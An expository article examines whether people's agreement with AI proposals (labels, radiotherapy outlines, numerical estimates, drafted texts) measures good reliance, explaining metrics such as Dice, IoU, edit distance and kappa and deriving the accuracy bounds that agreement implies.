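# Agreement with an AI's proposal as a measure of good human-AI cooperation

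## What it means to correct an AI's proposal

In many workplaces, an AI system now produces a first draft and a person corrects it. The draft can be a label on a text, the outline of an organ on a scan, a numerical estimate or a paragraph. The person keeps what seems right, changes the rest and submits the result. Software that stores both versions can measure how much of the draft the person kept, which researchers call agreement. Agreement alone can't show that the AI did its job and that the person checked the draft and found little to fix, although people often interpret a high score that way. Whether they are right depends on facts about the person, the AI and the task that the comparison leaves out.

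### The workflow in two settings

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) shows correction in its simplest form. The team wanted to train small language models to detect 24 emotions and related qualities in Polish texts, from "sad" to "ironic". A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, went over each text three times and marked every quality true or false, and the majority vote became the proposed label. Two human annotators then received 40 text fragments with the labels already filled in, checked each label and corrected those they disagreed with. They had no formal definitions, because the team wanted intuitive judgements to match the simple instructions given to the model.

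The corrected labels matched the model's in 70% to 80% of cases, about as often as the two annotators matched each other. Langner and colleagues call these results "encouraging". The team then had the annotators label from scratch, without the model's labels. Agreement dropped only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the annotators went back to correcting the model's labels for the next 160 fragments.

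Before radiotherapy for rectal cancer, oncologists trace on a CT scan the region to irradiate and the healthy organs to spare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, describe how their hospital in Beijing does this. The planning software sends the scan to a server, a neural network draws the outlines, and an oncologist adjusts them. A senior colleague with more than 15 years of experience then reviews and modifies the outlines, and the department approves them at a joint round. The final outlines are therefore the work of several people, although the comparison with the network's draft treats them as the work of one person.

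### Four quantities, two of them on record

The analysis below uses four terms. The AI proposal is the output that a person can accept, change or reject. The independent judgement is the answer the same person gives, or would have given, without seeing the proposal. The final answer is what the person submits after seeing the proposal. The reference answer is the one treated as correct when scoring the other three. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of AI-supported medical diagnosis on the same four: the clinician's first judgement, the AI's advice, the final decision and the correct diagnosis.

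An ordinary correction log records only the proposal and the final answer. It doesn't record the person's independent judgement, because they saw the proposal before forming a view. A reference answer is usually missing too, since a team that already had one would have less need of the correction. In the Polish project, the annotators' labels were themselves the check on the model. Wang and colleagues used no reference in the main part of their study, which covered 150 patients, and measured accuracy on a separate set of 21 patients.

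A project can record the missing judgement if it plans to. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speakers' attributes in several languages, annotators make their own first decision before they see the model's output, to avoid anchoring, the pull of a first value or draft on a later judgement. The extra 50% in the Polish project gives some idea of how much longer this takes.

Wang and colleagues made a rougher comparison at the Beijing hospital. They ran their first AI system on the scans of 50 patients treated before it was introduced, whose doctors had never seen an AI draft. The AI's outlines of healthy organs overlapped with the doctors' by 0.80 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical outlines. For 50 later patients, whose doctors had edited the AI's draft, the average was 0.88, so most of the agreement was present without the draft's influence. For the region to irradiate, the overlap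 was 0.87 without a draft and 0.88 with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups were different patients, though similar in age, sex, cancer stage and tumour position, so the comparison gives an average for the department and cannot show what a particular doctor would have drawn without the draft.

### Agreement, reliance, trust and compliance

Agreement is how often, or how closely, final answers match the AI's proposals, and it can be calculated from the logged proposals and final answers alone. Reliance is the part of a final answer that is due to the proposal, so measuring it also requires knowing or estimating the person's independent judgement. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a count of accepted outputs mixes people who relied on the AI with people who thought the same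 thing anyway.

Trust is a belief that the AI is dependable. It often accompanies reliance, but people also rely on tools they doubt, to save time or because the job requires it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their trust in an AI and willingness to depend on it correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

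Compliance means adopting a proposal or leaving it in place without judging it to be right. People comply because the proposal is already there, because someone expects them to or because it is easier. Compliance can produce good results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, gives the example of users who accept everything a highly accurate system suggests. They perform well, but they are "merely complying".

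Accuracy is how well final answers match reference answers. Appropriate reliance means following correct proposals and overriding wrong ones. Accepting a wrong proposal is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

A small invented case shows how these differ. An annotator must say whether each of ten texts evokes anger. The AI's proposals are right on texts 1 to 8 and wrong on 9 and 10. Alone, she would have been right on seven texts (1 to 6 and 9) and wrong on 7, 8 and 10. But it is late and her supervisor wants the batch, so she submits all ten proposals unchanged, the last four without reading them. In a questionnaire afterwards, she rates the tool poorly.

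Her agreement is 100%, but her reliance is much lower because the proposals changed only three of her answers (7, 8 and 9). Her trust is low, and she merely complied on the last four texts. Her accuracy still rises from 70% to 80%, but her reliance was not appropriate because she accepted both wrong proposals, one of which replaced a correct answer of her own. A colleague who kept the first eight proposals and corrected the last two would score 80% on agreement and 100% on accuracy.

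### Why people use agreement anyway

Agreement takes little work to measure. A hospital's planning system already contains the AI's outline and the approved one, and a script can compare thousands of pairs overnight without taking any more of a specialist's time. Measuring agreement also doesn't require a known correct answer, which matters most for tasks that can't have one, such as identifying the emotions a text evokes or judging the quality of a paragraph. Even Ibrahim and colleagues, who think simple agreement stops working as a measure for chatbots, recommend tracking how much a final text differs from the draft as one way to measure reliance in finer detail.

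The measure is also the right one for some purposes. Wang and colleagues describe the distance between draft and approved outline as a direct measure of how much editing doctors have to do, which is fair, at least for the size of the changes. Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea without software in an evaluation for the English health service, *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*. Reviewers rated 396 sets of AI outlines by the editing required and found that 15.9% needed no edits and 64.4% only minor ones. The evaluation describes the outlines as "generally well accepted". A department can use figures like these to plan its staffing.

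Corrections that stay close to the draft do not by themselves show that the person relies on the AI as much as they should. That inference, which few people state outright, requires that most proposals were right, that the person examined them, and that the parts left unchanged needed no change. The log contains no direct evidence for any of these conditions. Wang and colleagues go beyond editing effort when they interpret the rise in overlap from 0.80 to 0.88 as a shift in doctors' acceptance of the AI's outlines and reliance on them. This is reasonable as a claim about reliance, because they have the earlier patients to compare with, but the overlap figures do not show whether the doctors relied on the right outlines.

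*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) makes a similar inference in a study of video labelling. People who started from AI suggestions matched the group consensus about as well as people who started without them, and the paper concludes that users "actively verify and correct automatic suggestions". It measures agreement with the consensus rather than with the AI's suggestions, but it still treats a match between answers as evidence of checking. People who accepted mostly sensible suggestions with little thought could have produced the same match.

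There is evidence that people who can correct an AI's proposals do not always correct many of them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. The annotators could change any suggestion, but they adopted many of them, which moved the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. The suggestions did not make them faster, but they felt more confident. Because the tasks were subjective, we cannot say whether the labels got worse.

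### How common these measures are in research

Raees and Papangelis give the best recent count of how often experiments use each measure. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, got 729 results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour and not only by questionnaire. Sixteen of the 22 report the accuracy of final decisions. Eight report the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the AI's. The review also gives eight for the switch fraction, although its appendix lists only seven. Of the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the switch fraction is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

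These counts understate how common the measures are, since the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. *Assessing appropriate reliance*, a 2024 survey of the metrics by Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues, found that most focus on agreement. Campagner and colleagues add that several popular measures are called "reliance" but ignore the person's first decision, so they effectively measure agreement.

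According to Raees and Papangelis, neither agreement nor switching shows whether reliance was appropriate. Their table shows why. It lists eight possible outcomes for a yes/no question, which two main schools of thought classify differently. The "traditional" classification uses only the proposal and the final answer, while the "appropriateness" classification includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

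| Independent judgement | AI proposal | Final answer | Agreement with AI | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | yes | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | no | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | no | under-reliance | wrong self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | yes | appropriate | right AI reliance |
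| right | wrong | wrong | yes | over-reliance | wrong AI reliance |
| right | wrong | right | no | appropriate | right self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | no | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | yes | appropriate | not counted |

Four of the eight combinations count as agreement, and two of those four end in a wrong answer. Switching is a stricter measure because it requires a change of mind, but it still counts people who corrected a mistake by following the AI together with people who gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

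In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessment of each source. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments matched, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether they matched or not. Seeing the separate assessments did not make participants better at telling right advice from wrong.

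"Over-reliance" also has a different meaning under each view. If the person and the AI make the same mistake independently, it counts as over-reliance under the traditional view but is not counted under the appropriateness view. Of the 22 studies, ten follow the traditional view, ten follow the appropriateness view, and two follow a third, the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the decision did good or harm. Raees and Papangelis themselves define over-reliance in their text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only people who were right first and then changed to a wrong answer. A reader comparing over-reliance rates from two studies has to check which definition each one used.

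The choice of measure affects the results in practice. Campagner and colleagues applied their measure to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely. It was strongest for X-rays. With MRI scans, when the AI was right and a clinician's first answer was wrong, the odds of the clinician keeping that answer were about seven times the odds of switching to the right one.

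Measures of this kind need the person's independent judgement. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, participants answered first, then saw the advice, then revised. In correction work, people see the AI's proposal without answering first. They can also change it, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have paid little attention to such situations. An oncologist who redraws one edge of a bladder outline has neither accepted the proposal nor rejected it, so even a simple count of agreements needs a rule for how closely the final outline must match the AI's.

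## How closeness to the proposal is calculated

How researchers compare a proposal with the final answer depends on the kind of output. For labels, they check whether the two match. Numbers, outlines and texts can differ slightly or completely, so for those they calculate a distance or an overlap.

### Labels

When the AI proposes a label, the usual measure is the agreement fraction. To calculate it, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on whether people who overrate their own competence rely badly on AI, divides the number of decisions that match the AI's by the total.

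It is hard to decide what counts as one decision. In the Polish emotion project, each text carried 24 true-or-false labels. An annotator who changes two labels on every text has 22/24, or 92%, agreement if each label counts as one decision, but zero if each whole text does.

Counting single labels also gives credit for easy matches. If a typical text has only three of the 24 qualities, an AI that marked every quality false would detect none of them but still agree with a careful annotator on 21 of the 24 labels (88%). The formula weights all labels equally, so correcting a trivial label lowers the score as much as correcting the label the project needs most.

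### Numbers

For a numerical estimate, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between the proposal and the final answer. If the AI values a flat at $500,000 and the person submits $460,000, the difference is $40,000, or 8% of the proposal.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used this measure in an experiment on apartment prices. Participants saw a model's prediction and then gave their own estimate. On typical apartments, the researchers interpreted a small difference between the two as following the model. On unusual apartments that the model priced much too high, they hoped for a large difference, which would mean that people had corrected the mistake.

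Averaging the differences loses more information. Nine unchanged estimates and one that moved by $100,000 have the same average difference as ten estimates that each moved by $10,000. The absolute value also removes the direction of the change, so a log of differences won't show whether people keep lowering the AI's prices. The log also doesn't show how far people moved from their own first estimates, which the weight of advice measures.

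### Outlines

An outline on a scan encloses a set of pixels, and two formulas compare such sets. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the pixels inside both outlines by the pixels inside at least one of them. The Dice coefficient divides twice the shared pixels by the sum of the two sizes:

IoU = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the AI's outline contains 100 pixels, the corrected one contains 110, and they share 90. Together they cover 120 pixels, so IoU is 90/120 = 0.75, while Dice is 180/210 = 0.86. Dice = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so either score can be calculated from the other. Dice is higher unless the outlines are identical or don't overlap at all, so a reader who sees "an overlap of 0.86" needs to know which formula produced it.

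Both scores depend heavily on the size of the structure. Shifting a square of 10 by 10 pixels sideways by one pixel gives a Dice score of 0.90, but the same shift gives only 0.67 for a square of 3 by 3 pixels. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), an illustrated guide to such problems, gives an example with three large structures and one small one, in which the overall average looks good although the score for the small structure is much lower.

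Pooling the pixels of all structures makes this worse. The two squares average 0.78 if we score them separately but score 0.88 if we pool them, because the large square contains most of the pixels. A doctor could add a small tumour that the AI had missed and barely change the pooled score. If we score that tumour separately, its overlap is zero, however small it is. If both outlines are empty, the formula divides zero by zero, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists empty outlines among the common sources of error. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for choosing measures, advises grouping structures by size when sizes vary and adding a boundary measure for small structures.

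Boundary measures can rank the same corrections very differently from Dice scores. *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model* (Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 lung cancer patients in Munich for whom physicians corrected an AI's organ outlines before treatment. The heart had a median Dice score of 0.97, yet physicians redrew a median of 441 mm of its boundary, more than for any other organ. The left bronchial tree, part of the airways, had the lowest Dice score, 0.82, but only 6 mm of redrawn boundary. In five cases the AI had skipped one to three slices of the heart or aorta, and filling these in adds little volume but a lot of boundary. The boundary measure also left out changes of less than 3 mm, which probably excludes more of the corrections to a narrow airway than to a heart.

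Neither score reflected how long the corrections took. The airway took a median of 86 seconds to correct and the heart 56. Delopoulos and colleagues suggest that small errors close to a tumour may take a long time to fix even when overall overlap is high. Their correlations are rough because they had so few patients, but *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations*, which covers a larger set of 329 corrected outlines of the chest cavity, also found that Dice was only weakly related to correction time. Dice correlated with time at −0.25 (negative because more overlap goes with less work), while the length of redrawn boundary correlated at 0.69. A department that wants to estimate workload should therefore measure the redrawn boundary, at least for structures like the chest cavity.

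### Texts

The standard measure for text is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1.

*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) used it on contributions to citizen consultations that a language model had rewritten for clarity and human annotators had then corrected. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of the three versions. On average, the corrected version was closer to the original than the model's version was, which suggests that the annotators had moved the text back towards the citizens' own words. The distance between the model's version and the corrected one could not have shown this alone.

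Other projects count the words that people change. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. The software vendor counted the words that physicians added, deleted or replaced, then divided that count by the number of words in the final note. Eighteen edits in a 200-word final note therefore count as a 9% change. The choice of denominator matters, since a physician who cuts a 100-word draft to 40 words has made 60 edits, or 150% of the final note.

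None of these counts measures how much an edit matters. Physicians who rated the drafts in the study found potentially serious errors, including a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Fixing either takes a few words. By these counts, a physician who polished the style of every paragraph but missed the diabetes error would have edited more than one who corrected only that error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes a related criticism of similarity scores for whole notes, which do not identify the content that clinicians changed.

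*Time Is Effort* (2025), a paper on grammar correction tools, distinguishes three kinds of editing effort, following research on machine translation. Technical effort is the amount of editing, cognitive effort is the thinking it requires, and temporal effort is the time it takes. Edit distance measures technical effort directly but is only a proxy for the other two.

It can be a poor proxy when people move text around. Swapping two paragraphs takes a few seconds with cut and paste, but the Levenshtein distance can run to several hundred edits, as if the person had deleted one paragraph and typed it again. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, proposed a distance that treats a moved block as a single unit. It uses LZ77, a compression algorithm that splits a text into phrases, each of them the longest stretch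 that has already appeared earlier. A character that has not appeared before forms its own phrase. If LZ is the number of phrases, S the draft and T the final text, then:

d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

The vertical bar separates the two texts. The formula counts the extra phrases needed to write the final text for someone who already has the draft. For example, if the draft is "abcdef" and the final text is "defabc", the draft has six phrases, one for each new letter. The combined text has three more: the separator, "def" and "abc". The compression distance is 3, compared with 2 for an unchanged copy. The Levenshtein distance is 6. Longer blocks would increase the Levenshtein distance but leave the compression distance at 3.

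To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had a language model answer 200 accounting questions without access to expert material. Four accountants with access to the expert text then each corrected every answer, which produced 800 timed edits. Compression distance correlated with editing time slightly better than Levenshtein distance did, at 0.71 against 0.68. The gap widened to 0.81 against 0.59 when the researchers added the expert text to the draft before calculating, so that a passage copied from it counted as a single small edit. Most of compression distance's advantage in this test therefore came from recognising pasted material. On translations that five professionals had corrected, the two measures were about equal, possibly because the editing software did not support moving blocks.

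Later work has not confirmed the advantage of compression distance. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on logs of people writing with AI suggestions. Compression distance correlated with editing time at 0.582 and Levenshtein distance at 0.587. Their own measure, which gives more weight to changes in facts, methods and reasoning, reached 0.686. For example, correcting a laboratory temperature from 273 K to 298 K changes only two characters, but the writer may need to check the laboratory records. This weighting handles small but vital edits more directly than compression does. But they still judged the measures by how well they predict editing time, and an important correction can be quick if the person already knows the answer.

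### Relative agreement

"Relative" can mean relative to size. *Nested-block self-attention for robust radiotherapy planning segmentation* (2021) divides the number of boundary pixels that a person added or deleted by the total number of boundary pixels, so 40 edited pixels on a boundary of 400 give a ratio of 0.1. Such ratios become unstable for small structures, so *Implementation of a Commercial Deep Learning-Based Auto Segmentation Software in Radiotherapy* reports percentage changes in volume for structures above 15 cubic centimetres and absolute changes for smaller ones.

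*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) calculates a "benefit ratio", the share of the possible improvement from AI that each human-AI team achieved. The median was about 0.46. Raees and Papangelis found a different measure, "relative AI reliance", in ten of their 22 experiments. It takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and calculates the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

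Relative agreement has no single standard formula. For correction work, it is most useful as agreement measured against a baseline. *Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) lists measures of agreement, switching, weight of advice and delegation from earlier studies, then adds new ones. The study's participants had to choose relevant columns from an unfamiliar dataset, and nobody knew the right number of columns. Three common baselines are chance, the AI's accuracy, and the answers of people who never saw a proposal.

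**Chance.** Suppose an AI says "yes" on 90% of items, and a person who never looks at its proposals also says "yes" on 90%. If their answers are independent, both say "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82% of items without any influence or shared insight. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

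At 82% agreement, kappa is 0. At 91%, it is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

The correction can be large in real data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of scientists judge whether criticisms in peer reviews were correct. For criticisms by human reviewers, the scientists agreed with each other 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance agreement was about 83%. For criticisms by AI reviewers, agreement was only three points higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47.

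Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.81 for the same human reviews. It is less sensitive to lopsided answers, but this is not always an advantage, since it gives 0.78 even for the independent pair above. Kappa is also limited in correction work, because someone who accepts every proposal unread scores a perfect 1 if the proposals include both "yes" and "no".

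The AI's accuracy can serve as a baseline for agreement. If 80% of proposals are right, a person who keeps all of those and fixes the others agrees with the AI 80% of the time. Agreement of 95% would mean that at least 15% of all items are wrong proposals the person accepted. Agreement of exactly 80% is harder to interpret, because rejected right proposals can offset accepted wrong ones. This baseline requires reference answers.

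*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (Ren, Pardos and Li, 2024) asked 22 undergraduates to tag 30 school maths problems with the skills they required. Half the students saw three tags recommended by a model, and the other half never saw them. The study counted an overlap whenever a student's choice included a recommended tag, at three levels of detail from broad fields such as geometry down to single skills. The last three columns below apply different formulas for relative agreement to these results.

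| Level of detail | Saw AI tags | Did not see them | Difference | Ratio | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad field | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 69% |
| Middle level | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 66% |
| Single skill | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 68% |

The tags had almost four times as much effect on single skills as on broad fields when measured by the difference between the two scores, but about the same effect at every level when measured as a share of the gap to full agreement. Both calculations are legitimate, so a study that reports relative agreement has to give the formula and the two original scores. The students who saw the tags also got fewer problems exactly right (11.5% against 17.6%), but with only 11 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance when compared person by person.

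### What to report with a score

A reader can interpret an agreement score only if the study also reports the unit, the baseline, the share of items people left unchanged, and how much scores vary between people. Reporting the unit means giving the formula and saying whether agreement is measured by label or text, by character or word, and by single organ or whole scan.

The share of unedited items matters because different editing habits can produce the same average. If the average note has 10% of its words changed, physicians may have reworded a tenth of every note, or they may have left nine notes in ten alone and completely rewritten the other one. For the AI scribe, Taylor and colleagues report that the median note had 9.0% of its words changed and that physicians left 14.9% of notes entirely unedited.

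The amount of editing varied widely between physicians. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, so the median is a poor guide to how much any particular physician edits. Editing can also vary with experience. In *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of AI outlines for cervical cancer radiotherapy, between 31% and 70% of cases needed no edits, depending on the reader's experience. Junior doctors edited an average of 1.7 slices per case and experts 0.4. Without a reference, a lower figure for experts could mean that they recognised good outlines or that they checked less.

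Taylor and colleagues have no comparison group of physicians who wrote notes without the scribe. The nearest thing to a baseline is a set of 356 drafts that physicians rated for errors. They had no quality concerns about 68% of these drafts. Physicians edited 85% of the notes that had editing data. The two sets of notes differ, but the gap suggests that many edits were matters of style or preference.

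## What agreement can and cannot say about accuracy

An agreement score doesn't show how accurate the final answers are, but together with the share of the AI's proposals that are right, it gives the lowest and highest accuracy possible. These limits are a few percentage points apart for some combinations of the two numbers, and so far apart for others that they rule out very little.

### The limits for yes/no answers

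Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Two reviewers each keep 80 of its answers and change 20, so both have an agreement rate of 80%. The first reviewer changes the 20 wrong answers, so all 100 of her final answers are right, while the second changes 20 right answers and ends up with only 60 right.

To find the range for other numbers, let a be the share of proposals that are right, r the share that the person keeps, and x the share that is both right and kept. A final answer is right if the person kept a right proposal or changed a wrong one, because changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always gives the right one. The share of proposals that the person changed and that were wrong is 1 − a − r + x, so:

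final accuracy = x + (1 − a − r + x) = 1 − a − r + 2x

The share x can't be larger than a or r. It also can't be smaller than zero or than a + r − 1. For example, if 80% of proposals are right and the person keeps 80%, at least 60% must be both. Inserting the smallest and largest possible x gives the limits:

|a + r − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − r|

The table applies them to an AI that is right 80% of the time. The last column assumes that the person picks at random which proposals to keep.

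| Agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy if kept at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 75% | 85% | 77% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive these limits for any AI that does better than chance. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) had already described the range in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They point out that if the AI's accuracy and people's agreement are both 66.7%, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. For 90% agreement with the same AI, they print a range of 43.3% to 77.7%, but the formula gives 56.7% to 76.7%.

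Very high agreement means that final accuracy is close to the AI's, whether that is high or low, because the two can't differ by more than the share of proposals that people changed. At 95% agreement, they are within five percentage points of each other. For low agreement, Schoeffer and colleagues show that people can't be more accurate than the AI if their rate of agreement is below 2a − 1, where a is the AI's accuracy. This threshold is 60% for an AI that is right 80% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

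Accuracy alone is just as poor a guide to how people used the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI with 70% accuracy and two kinds of explanation, each of which raises final accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first kind, people keep only 30% of the AI's proposals, all of them correct. With the second, they keep 90%, and the proposals they change were all correct.

If a study of yes/no decisions reports the AI's accuracy, agreement and final accuracy, a reader can solve the equation above for x and work out how often participants kept or changed right and wrong proposals. Schoeffer and colleagues do this for an earlier experiment on static and interactive explanations. The AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations agreed with it 85.9% of the time, and 61.5% of their final answers were right. They must have kept right proposals in 57.4% of all cases and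 wrong ones in 28.5%. They changed wrong proposals in 4.1% of cases and right ones in 10.0%, so most of their changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### More than two options

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can replace a wrong proposal with another wrong answer. The upper limit stays the same, but the lower limit becomes max(0, a + r − 1).

The number of answer options matters when the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's rate of agreement are both low. Suppose an AI gets 30 of 100 questions right, and a reviewer keeps 30 of its answers, all of them wrong. She changes the other 70, of which 30 were right and 40 were wrong. If the questions are yes/no, changing the 40 wrong answers makes them right, so her accuracy is 40%. If each question has four options, she can replace those 40 with other wrong answers, so her accuracy can be zero.

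When a task has more than two possible answers, the lower limit on final accuracy for the AI with 80% accuracy and 80% agreement is still 60%. But a reviewer who changes exactly the 20 wrong proposals can now reach anywhere from 80% to 100%, because they may recognise an error without knowing the right answer. The AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy therefore no longer determine how many right and how many wrong proposals the reviewer changed. Schoeffer and colleagues do not report this breakdown for the image-labelling experiment they analyse.

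### Outlines and numbers

Outlines are rarely right or wrong as a whole, so we use distances to set limits on their error. If we know how far the AI's outline is from the true one and how far the final outline is from the AI's, then by the triangle inequality the final outline's distance from the true one is at most the sum of those two distances and at least the difference between them.

One minus intersection over union (IoU) is a distance that obeys this rule. If the AI's outline has an IoU of 0.8 with the truth, its distance from the truth is 0.2. If the final outline has an IoU of 0.9 with the AI's, the distance between the two outlines is 0.1. The final outline is then between 0.1 and 0.3 from the truth, so its IoU with the truth is between 0.7 and 0.9.

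Two doctors' corrections can realistically agree equally well with an AI's outline but differ in accuracy. Suppose an organ and the AI's outline of it each cover 90 pixels and share 80. Together they cover 100 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.8. One doctor adds the 10 organ pixels the AI missed, and the corrected outline has an IoU of 0.9 with both the AI's outline and the organ. Another doctor instead deletes nine pixels that do belong to the organ. Her outline also has an IoU of 0.9 with the AI's, but its IoU with the organ is 0.71.

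*A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives two short proofs that the triangle inequality holds ("Jaccard" is another name for IoU). One proof goes roughly like this. The distance between two outlines is the number of pixels in only one of them, divided by the number in at least one. Any pixel that lies in only one of the final and true outlines must also be a mismatch between the AI's outline and one of those two, so it counts in one of the AI's distances. If the AI's outline extends beyond both, the extra pixels add to the top and bottom of the fractions. Adding the same number to the top and bottom of a fraction that is at most 1 can't make it smaller, so the AI's two distances always sum to at least the distance between the final and true outlines.

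*A Guide to Similarity Measures* (2024) notes that one minus the Dice coefficient, by contrast, violates the triangle inequality. For example, suppose the AI outlines 20 pixels, the organ is the left 10, and the doctor mistakenly keeps only the right 10. The AI's outline has a Dice score of 0.67 with both the organ and the final outline. If the triangle inequality held, the final outline would score at least 0.33 against the organ, but it scores zero because the two don't overlap.

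A department that has only Dice scores can first convert them to IoU using the formula IoU = Dice ÷ (2 − Dice). The median Dice scores from Munich, 0.97 for the heart and 0.82 for the left bronchial tree, convert to IoUs of 0.94 and 0.69. With corrections of that size, a final outline can be better or worse than the AI's by at most 0.06 for the heart and about 0.3 for the airway.

For numerical estimates, the triangle inequality also limits how far the final error can differ from the AI's error to the amount by which the person changes the estimate. If the AI's price for a flat is $40,000 too high or too low and the person changes it by $10,000, the final price is off by between $30,000 and $50,000.

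### Matching agreement to the AI's accuracy

A person who corrects every one of an AI's errors and changes nothing else agrees with the AI at a rate equal to its accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues call this rate the "optimal level of adherence", and they describe agreement above it as over-reliance and agreement below it as under-reliance. They add that perfect accuracy also requires the person to keep the right proposals and change the wrong ones. Without that condition, the rate is of little use as a target, because a person can reach it while keeping wrong proposals and changing right ones.

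Take a person who can't tell right proposals from wrong ones and keeps 80% of them at random. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person keeps right proposals in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and changes wrong ones in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for an accuracy of 68%. Accepting everything would give 80%. In general, the expected accuracy of random acceptance on yes/no questions is:

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

For this AI, each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy. Someone who can't spot errors therefore does best by accepting every proposal, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. The person then contributes nothing to accuracy, but accepting proposals only as often as the AI is right would make the results worse.

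The rule can also mislead when people spot some errors. Suppose one reviewer checks 100 of the AI's answers, corrects 8 of its 20 errors and wrongly changes 2 right answers. Her agreement is 90% and her accuracy is 86%. A colleague corrects 10 errors but also changes 10 right answers, so his agreement and accuracy are both 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy. He does better under the rule, even though she is more accurate. A better test for yes/no questions is whether more than half of a person's changes correct an error, because otherwise the changes don't raise accuracy above the AI's.

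In two of the experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse, agreement moved closer to the AI's accuracy while final accuracy fell. In a study of explanations and fairness, the AI was right 57.1% of the time. Explanations that highlighted gendered features reduced agreement from 59.6% to 56.5% and final accuracy from 59.5% to 58.0%. In the image-labelling experiment, where the AI was right 59.1% of the time, asking people for their own answer first had the same two effects. The changes in the fairness study are small, but they do not support using the AI's accuracy as a target for agreement.

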